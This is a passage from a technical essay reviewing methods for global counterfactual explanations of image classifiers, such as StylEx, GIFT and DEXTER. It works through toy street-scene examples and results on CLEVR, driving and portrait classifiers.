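For retinas, the ordinary generator drew only healthy eyes, so no choice of attributes could have produced the disease. For cats and dogs, it took 40 attributes to flip the model's output on 94 per cent of the pictures, so a shorter list would have worked on fewer of them.

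People could usually recognise the attributes. When asked to describe the top attribute for perceived age, all the participants used the word "glasses". In this respect StylEx is more informative than a g-direction, which may alter the skin on one face and the lip on another.

However, the ranking reflects average effects across the dataset. For one person whom the classifier judged old, the researchers tested each attribute separately and found five that each had a considerable effect on the output. These were not the five highest-ranked attributes. Testing only the highest-ranked ones on that portrait would have missed others that mattered more there.

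### From portraits to streets

Portraits suit these methods because the eyes and mouth occupy nearly the same place in every picture. In street scenes, the meaning of "add a car on the left" depends on the layout of the street. Three metres to the left of the camera may be the next lane on a wide road and the pavement on a narrow one. A direction that always adds a car at the same point in the picture would block the left lane in some photographs and make the car overlap a shop window in others.

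A more abstract latent direction might adapt to the scene, just as the age direction altered different parts of different faces. But the code would have to represent the lane and its occupants consistently across streets, and the published tests on faces and X-rays give little evidence about whether it does.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a classifier judges whether a car can go left, and an attribute shifts another car nearby sideways. On half the streets, the other car stands to the right of the left lane, so shifting it left blocks the lane and raises the score for "no" by 3, while shifting it right lowers the score by 1. On the other half, it is parked on the left verge, and the effects are reversed. Each shift then has an average effect of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. StylEx discards an attribute if raising and lowering it both increase the average score, because it treats the attribute's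 effect as inconsistent. It would therefore drop the other car's position, although that position is decisive on every street.

Splitting the streets by where the car stands would solve the problem. AReS can split loan applicants into groups because its tables have named columns. For photographs, somebody first has to extract the relevant facts, and may miss the one that separates the groups.

Another approach applies the same change to every picture but chooses where to apply it in each one. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a map of the concepts in a scene to select which patches to edit, so the same "road" direction could act on the lower left of one photograph and the centre of another. The published example covers only the driveway photograph, where each edit removed one concept before adding another. Removing the road alone more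 than halved the classifier's confidence in "driveway", but removing the building raised it slightly, so removing the building may have been unnecessary for the change to "runway".

Another approach is to combine local explanations. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) measures how much each described feature changes between a picture and its counterfactual, then aggregates these scores over many pictures. The method was tested on handwritten digits and portraits. On street scenes, the aggregated scores would be biased toward small edits because the local searches are.

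*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), by contrast, treats repetition across photographs as a possible fault. But the repetition may come either from the method or from the classifier relying on the same few concepts in every photograph.

### Flipping every input without showing every route

A change that applies to many inputs may not be the only one that does. On the five streets with a close car, moving the car as far as necessary flips every output with a single change and the lowest possible average distance, so the explanation is excellent on all three measures. But it doesn't show that switching off the car's brake lights would also produce Go on all five streets.

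Adding the brake lights to the list would not increase the share flipped, which is already 100 per cent. In AReS's score, a second correct rule for people who already have one leaves "wrong" and "covered" unchanged and adds to the penalties, so the total falls. GLOBE-CE adds directions according to how many more inputs they flip, so a second direction that flips the same inputs adds nothing. StylEx sets a picture aside once one attribute explains it. All three methods look for enough changes to flip the dataset, which is a sensible way to get a short summary but does not reward finding a second way to flip the same input.

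In experiments on faces, *Global Counterfactual Directions* learned age directions from five source faces, and on average each direction flipped the model's output on about 96 per cent of 128 test images. Any two directions with that rate must both work on at least 92 per cent of the images. Yet directions from different sources had visibly different effects on the eyes and chin. A user who saw only one direction would have an explanation for nearly every face but would miss changes that the others show. All of the directions also altered the skin, so some may flip the output through the same change.

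A method could reward completeness by counting pairs of inputs and routes instead of just inputs. It would then get credit for two routes on the same street, moving the car and switching off its brake lights. But it would first have to remove unnecessary changes from each edit, since a direction that always makes both changes flips the output on every street without showing that either change is enough on its own. StylEx comes closest when it tests attributes separately on one picture, although that finds only routes with a single change.

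*A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, by Becker, Burkart and colleagues, aims for completeness without looking for one change that works for many inputs. Its method divides the whole range of possible inputs into boxes by halving the range of every feature, classifies random points in each box, and divides a box again if its points get different labels. To explain an input, the method searches outwards from the input's box for boxes with another label, and it can continue past the nearest one to collect several counterfactuals.

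Dividing a box produces 2ᴰ smaller boxes, where D is the number of features, and Becker and colleagues found the method impractical beyond about 12 to 15 features. On a table of Titanic passengers, preparing the map took 10 seconds at a depth of two, 209 seconds at three and more than three hours at four. For a latent code of 512 numbers, a single division would produce about 10¹⁵⁴ boxes.

Even a finished map can be incomplete. The experiments used ten random points per box. If 5 per cent of a box belongs to another class, all ten points will miss that part about 60 per cent of the time. The map would then assign the whole box to one class, and a search through it could miss the only counterfactuals in the other class.

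## Whether many local counterfactuals can be turned into tested rules

A rule stated in words can apply to streets with different layouts. For example, the rule that a car in the left lane prevents a right turn describes a different edit for each photograph, because it doesn't refer to fixed pixels or a direction in a latent space. GIFT, a method by Zablocki and colleagues, derives such rules from many counterfactuals and tests them by editing more images. The paper first appeared in November 2024 and was published in a journal in 2026.

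The method has five stages.

1. A counterfactual method edits many images until the classifier's output flips.
2. A captioning model compares each image with its counterfactual and describes the differences in words.
3. A large language model reads all the descriptions and proposes rules.
4. Other models test each rule, first by looking for a correlation and then by adding or removing the feature that the rule mentions.
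5. A user combines rules or suggests new ones and tests them in the same way.

### From pairs of pictures to candidate rules

One counterfactual seldom identifies a rule, but several together can support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Suppose a red metal ball turns brown and the output changes from 1 to 0. As Zablocki and colleagues note, the classifier may be detecting red objects or red metal objects, or it may put images with brown objects in class 0. Suppose that in a second pair of images a red metal block becomes rubber, and the output again changes from 1 to 0. Of these three candidates, only "red metal object" fits both pairs, because the block is still red and nothing has turned brown.

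The captions are much cleaner for simple scenes than for streets. For CLEVR's computer-generated solids, the researchers used a captioner trained on such scenes, which writes single sentences such as "the red thing became purple". For streets and portraits, they used Pixtral, a general vision-language model, and gave it one handwritten example. Its caption for one pair of street pictures lists more vehicles in the leftmost lane, a green light, brighter buildings and several other differences. Pixtral also occasionally describes changes that aren't in the pictures.

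The language model in the third stage therefore has to separate a recurring cause from a lot of noise. It is instructed to look for testable factors "that appear consistently across many instances". It receives the two classes only as 0 and 1, so it can't infer a plausible rule from a label such as "cannot turn right".

### Two scores for a candidate rule

Before anyone edits a picture, a question-answering model checks which images already contain the concept in the rule, such as a red object. Write c for its yes/no answer and y for the classifier's output. The correlation score, directed information, is

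DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

H(c), the entropy of the concept, measures how uncertain one is about whether a randomly chosen image contains it. I(c; y), the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows the output:

I(c; y) = Σ p(c, y) log( p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y)) )

The sum runs over the four combinations of c and y. DI is 0 if the concept and the output are independent, and 1 if you can always tell from the output whether the concept is present. GIFT uses DI to discard weak candidates because computing it requires no editing.

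The causal concept effect (CaCE) measures what happens when an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The effect on one image x is

ICE(x) = M(x with the concept) − M(x without the concept)

where M is the output, 0 or 1. One of the two pictures is the original and the other is the edited copy. CaCE is the average over N images:

CaCE = (1/N) Σ ICE(x)

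A value of 1 means the concept determines the output for every image. The 2024 version takes the absolute value of the average, so the result doesn't depend on which class is labelled 1.

We can calculate the scores for the toy street classifier, which outputs Stop for a red light, a pedestrian, or a close car with its brake lights on. Suppose that red lights occur in 30 per cent of streets, pedestrians in 5 per cent, close cars in 40 per cent and brake lights in 50 per cent, all independently, and that every edit is perfect. A red light changes the output only in streets with no pedestrian (probability 0.95) and no close car with its brake lights on (probability 0.8), so its CaCE is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

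| Concept | DI | CaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Close car | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Brake lights | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Close car with brake lights on | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Under the rule, red lights and pedestrians have the same role, since either is always enough for Stop. The pedestrian has the lower CaCE only because red lights are more common, so they hide a pedestrian's effect more often than the reverse. The pedestrian's DI is lower still, because most streets with the output Stop have no pedestrian.

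Brake lights score low because they change the output only where the car ahead is close and there is no other hazard, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.27. On country roads where only 5 per cent of scenes have a close car, brake lights would have a CaCE of 0.03 with the same classifier. Testing the close car and its brake lights as one concept raises the score to 0.67, but somebody has to think of combining them. If GIFT discarded every concept with a DI below 0.15, neither the close car nor the brake lights would reach the editing test, and nothing would prompt a user to test them together.

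The sufficiency score that Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues used for faces fixes one problem, since other hazards no longer lower the pedestrian's score. On these streets, it is 1 for both the red light and the pedestrian but only 0.4 for the brake lights, so a feature that is only half of a cause still looks weak.

Opposite effects can also cancel in CaCE, as they can in StylEx's averages. If adding a police officer changes a classifier's output from Go to Stop on 30 per cent of streets and from Stop to Go on another 30 per cent, the officer's presence changes the output on 60 per cent of streets, but the CaCE is 0. Taking the absolute value after averaging does not help, because the effects have already cancelled.

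The 2025 revision therefore adds an estimate of the probability that a concept is both a necessary and a sufficient cause (PNS). For class 1, it is the share of images that have the output 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and for class 0 it is the reverse. As Zablocki and colleagues show,

CaCE = PNS₁ − PNS₀

For the police officer, the edit flips 30% of the images in each direction. The total, 60%, is more useful to someone looking for ways to change the model's output.

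### Hidden rules in simple scenes

The CLEVR test used 12 classifiers, trained with two network designs for each of six known rules, such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a yellow rubber object". GIFT made about 100 counterfactual pairs for each classifier, and the language model proposed between one and six rules. The tests used 200 images, half from each output class. For 11 of the 12 classifiers, the true rule was among the proposals and had the highest CaCE. As few as three pairs were enough for the language model to propose the right rule.

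In the failed case, the classifier detected red metal objects, but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object".

| Concept | DI (%) | CaCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Metal object | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Red object | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Red metal object | 65.5 | 61.6 |

As with the close car and its brake lights, these scores show a weak effect for each half and a strong one for the combination. Zablocki and colleagues made the combination by hand, knowing which rule they were looking for. An engineer without that knowledge might well have dropped "metal object" after seeing its CaCE of 11.6 per cent.

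To test whether comparing the pictures matters, the researchers gave the language model a separate description of each picture instead of a description of what changed between them. The model then proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. This is strong evidence that a counterfactual is most informative when compared with its original. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the separate descriptions came from a general captioner, while the CLEVR change captions came from one trained on CLEVR scenes.

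Zablocki and colleagues also call the verification stage critical because it shows the user which proposed rules to believe. On CLEVR, however, DI alone would have put the true rule first in the same 11 cases, according to their own figures. This is probably because colours and materials in these scenes vary largely independently, so the true concept correlates best with the output. The editing test should matter more where features often occur together, as they do in faces and streets.

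The CLEVR results also show how accurate the editing test is. If the classifier follows a rule exactly, and the detector and editor make no mistakes, the true rule has a CaCE of 100 per cent. The measured values for the 11 successes ranged from 24.2 to 71.7 per cent. The classifiers were at least 96 per cent accurate, so most of the shortfall probably comes from failed edits and errors in detecting objects.

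The metal and rubber rules scored lowest, possibly because a scene often contains several objects of the same material and the editor has to remove all of them. If it removes each object 85 per cent of the time, it removes all four metal objects from a scene only about half the time. The paper doesn't test this explanation. For any rule, a score of 45 per cent may mean that the concept matters in 45 per cent of images, or that it matters in nearly all of them and the editor often fails.

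Errors can also make an irrelevant concept appear to have an effect. The concept "rubber object" scored 8.6 per cent for one classifier of red metal objects, although rubber has no bearing on that rule. In the 2025 revision, "metal object" had a PNS of 13.6 per cent and a CaCE of 11.6 per cent for the failed case, so 2 per cent of images flipped in the wrong direction. Adding a metal object can't make a red metal object disappear, and removing one can't make it appear, so those flips must be mistakes by the editor, the detector or the classifier. Zablocki and colleagues suggest using a gap between the two scores to screen out wrong rules. In the toy scene, that screen would not catch brake lights, because they never push the output towards Go, even though they are only part of a cause.

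All six rules concern the presence of one kind of object. None involves shape or size, because the captioner can't describe changes in either. None resembles the toy rule, where either a red light or a pedestrian is enough, so the CLEVR results don't show how well GIFT finds several independent causes, which street scenes usually have.

### The planted flaw in the driving classifier

The driving test used the flawed classifier from OCTET's user study. Cars on the left could wrongly lead this classifier to predict "cannot turn right". GIFT made about 150 counterfactual pairs with OCTET, and the language model proposed 13 concepts. The table shows the three that went on to the editing test and some of the others.

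| Concept | DI (%) | CaCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7 | 51 |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3 | 45 |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0 | 27 |
| Stopped vehicles | 1.4 | – |
| Red traffic lights | 0.8 | – |
| Pedestrians on the road or pavement | 0.0 | – |

The planted flaw came second with 45 per cent. That is a success, because guessing did not find it. A language model that was told what the classifier was for and asked to imagine possible biases listed 15, including the weather, the day of the week and bicycle lanes, but not cars on the left. Separate descriptions of the pictures did not reveal the flaw either. GIFT also describes the flaw in a sentence, whereas some people in OCTET's user study missed it in the pictures.

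It took at least 20 pairs to find the flaw reliably. Zablocki and colleagues attribute the difference from CLEVR to the noisier captions.

The handwritten example that showed Pixtral how to describe a pair of street pictures may have helped. It begins with a left lane that was clear and is now blocked by a car. The example comes from a randomly chosen counterfactual, so it reflects what the classifier responds to, but it also showed Pixtral the exact change that GIFT was supposed to discover. Repeating the test with an example from an unrelated classifier would show how much the original example contributed.

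The top rule, "dense traffic", may overlap with the flaw, because an editor that makes traffic denser will often put cars in the left lane. Those cars could account for much of the rule's 51 per cent. Adding cars everywhere except the left lane would show whether they do, but GIFT doesn't run such tests on its own. A person also still has to recognise that the second rule is a fault and the third is reasonable.

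The correlation filter ranked the three tested concepts in the reverse order of their causal effects, giving the highest DI to traffic close to the car, which had the smallest effect. According to the 2025 revision, GIFT edits images only for concepts with a DI of at least 15 per cent. By the 2024 values, all three driving concepts, including the planted flaw, would have fallen below that threshold.

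The untested concepts are also a reason for caution. "Pedestrians on the road or pavement" had a DI of 0.0, but it combines people who block a turn with people who are walking past. If the second group is much larger, the correlation could vanish even if a pedestrian in the car's path always changes the output. An editing test with a pedestrian in the path could have checked for that effect.

### Combining weak causes in portraits

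For portraits, GIFT used counterfactuals from ACE to explain a classifier that outputs "old" or "young". The language model proposed 27 concepts, from wrinkles on the forehead to a detailed background. Correlation and causal effect differed much more clearly here than on CLEVR. A receding hairline had the highest DI, at 29.9 per cent, but changing it hardly affected the output. Glasses had the largest causal effect of any single concept, with a DI of only 16.5 per cent.

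| Concept | CaCE in 2024 (%) | CaCE in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Glasses | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 26.8 | 26.8 |

In the revised paper, the CaCE values for CLEVR and driving are unchanged, but several values for single facial concepts moved by a few percentage points, so the ranking of small effects is unreliable. Glasses rank first in both versions. Zablocki and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned a bias, because glasses and the label "old" often occur together in the training portraits.

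Glasses are also a real example of effects that partly cancel. In the revision, their PNS for "old" is 16.0 per cent and their CaCE is 11.5 per cent, so they had the opposite effect on 4.5 per cent of the portraits. Some of these reversals may be editing errors, but the CaCE alone would not show them.

Combining concepts more than doubled the effect of glasses, which is useful to know but is not a list of routes. The edit with all three features flips some portraits that glasses alone would have flipped, so the wrinkles are unnecessary for those portraits. To find the routes for one portrait, a tester would also have to try the six smaller combinations on it. Even the strongest combination left the output unchanged for most portraits, so most of the routes for those portraits must involve something else or require better edits.

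The search for combinations was also small. The researchers report seven, although 27 concepts form 351 pairs and 2,925 triples. Testing all the pairs on 200 portraits would take 70,200 edited pictures. The 2025 revision combined only concepts with a PNS of at least 5 per cent, which keeps the work manageable but can exclude concepts that together form a rare cause. Suppose a classifier responds only when three independent conditions are all present, and each occurs in 10 per cent of images. Each condition alone then has an effect of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so none would qualify.

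Zablocki and colleagues tried letting a language model explore combinations by itself, using the scores as feedback. They found the early results unsatisfactory but still consider the approach promising.

### How global the rules are

In the 2024 title, GIFT was a framework "for" global explanations, and the journal version changed "for" to the more cautious "towards". The change is justified because GIFT's proposals come from local counterfactuals, and a cause that appears in none of them won't be proposed unless a user thinks of it. Its rules are still global in the sense that they describe patterns across a dataset rather than a single photograph.

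Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator limits which explanations the first stage can find, and that STEEX and ACE, for instance, can't show whether an object's position matters. They propose using several counterfactual methods together. That would help where one method recolours objects and another moves them, but it would help less with new objects, which most of these methods have trouble inserting.

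The search's bias towards small edits also carries over into the rules. Suppose only 1 per cent of the counterfactuals add a pedestrian, because this is usually a larger edit than recolouring a light. Among 150 pairs, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one adds a pedestrian, but the expected number is only 1.5. A language model told to look for consistent patterns in long, noisy captions will probably treat one or two mentions as noise. Collecting more pairs makes a rare route more likely to appear at least once, but does not increase its share of the captions.

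The editing test has no such bias, because a text-guided editor adds the whole object at once. In the toy scene, a pedestrian has a CaCE of 0.56 even if local search never produces a pedestrian. So testing can confirm a rule that local search would almost never find, as long as someone proposes it.

A user who wants to test an object that never occurs in the images has to skip the correlation filter. If no photograph contains an overturned lorry, the entropy H(c) and the mutual information are both 0, so DI is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. CaCE is still defined because the editor can add an overturned lorry to every picture, but the result depends on whether the added lorry looks convincing.

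Text-guided editors are weakest on precise instructions, such as Zablocki and colleagues' example of moving a red car from the right of a black truck to its left. A correct rule about exact positions may therefore fail the test. Flaws in an edit can also flip the output by themselves, and GIFT doesn't compare its insertions with neutral edits of the same patch. The scores of irrelevant concepts roughly indicate the size of such errors on CLEVR, but the driving test used a different editor on much more complicated pictures.

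GIFT could reveal more about individual streets than it does now, because its editing test already produces the necessary information. If adding one concept to a photograph flips the model's output, and the edit changes nothing else that matters, then that single change is enough for that photograph. Averaging the results across photographs discards the record of which ones flipped. Keeping that record for 13 concepts and 200 streets would require 2,600 edited pictures and would give a table of the single changes that flip the output for each street, whether the edits are small or large. The table would cover only the listed concepts, and finding changes that involve several concepts would still require testing combinations.

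### Starting from a class instead of a photograph

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also produces candidate rules, but without query images. It adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that strongly activate the classifier for a chosen class. Language models then use these images to write a report on the class's decision patterns and biases. The method needs no training data, so it is useful to an outside tester who has the classifier but not its training images.

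Generating pictures from scratch removes the penalty on large edits, since there is no photograph to stay close to. A text-guided generator can draw a pedestrian as readily as a red light. But a search for strong activation would tend to put several hazards in the same picture. In the toy scoring formula where red lights and pedestrians each provide evidence for Stop, one clear hazard gives a score of 0.95 and two give 0.9975. A report on such pictures could mention the pedestrian that a counterfactual search misses, but leave unclear whether a pedestrian alone would be enough for Stop.

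The separate-caption test on CLEVR points to the same difficulty, since the language model usually failed to identify the rule when it couldn't compare two nearly identical pictures. The search in *DEXTER* selects images for strong activation, unlike the CLEVR test, so the 4-in-12 result doesn't directly apply. Still, a description of what typical "stop" pictures contain doesn't identify what would change the output on a given street.

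*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) takes the proposals from inside the classifier instead. The method isolates the internal features that matter most to a decision and uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to describe them. This could identify a factor that counterfactual searches seldom change, if CLIP can match it to a suitable description.

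Class images, internal features and local counterfactuals could all supply concepts for the same editing test. If a class image suggested a pedestrian, for example, the tester would count it as a cause only if adding one to images of real streets flipped the model's output. Comparing that edit with smaller ones would show whether the pedestrian alone was enough. If no listed concept flipped the output for a particular street, the tester would still have to try combinations of concepts.
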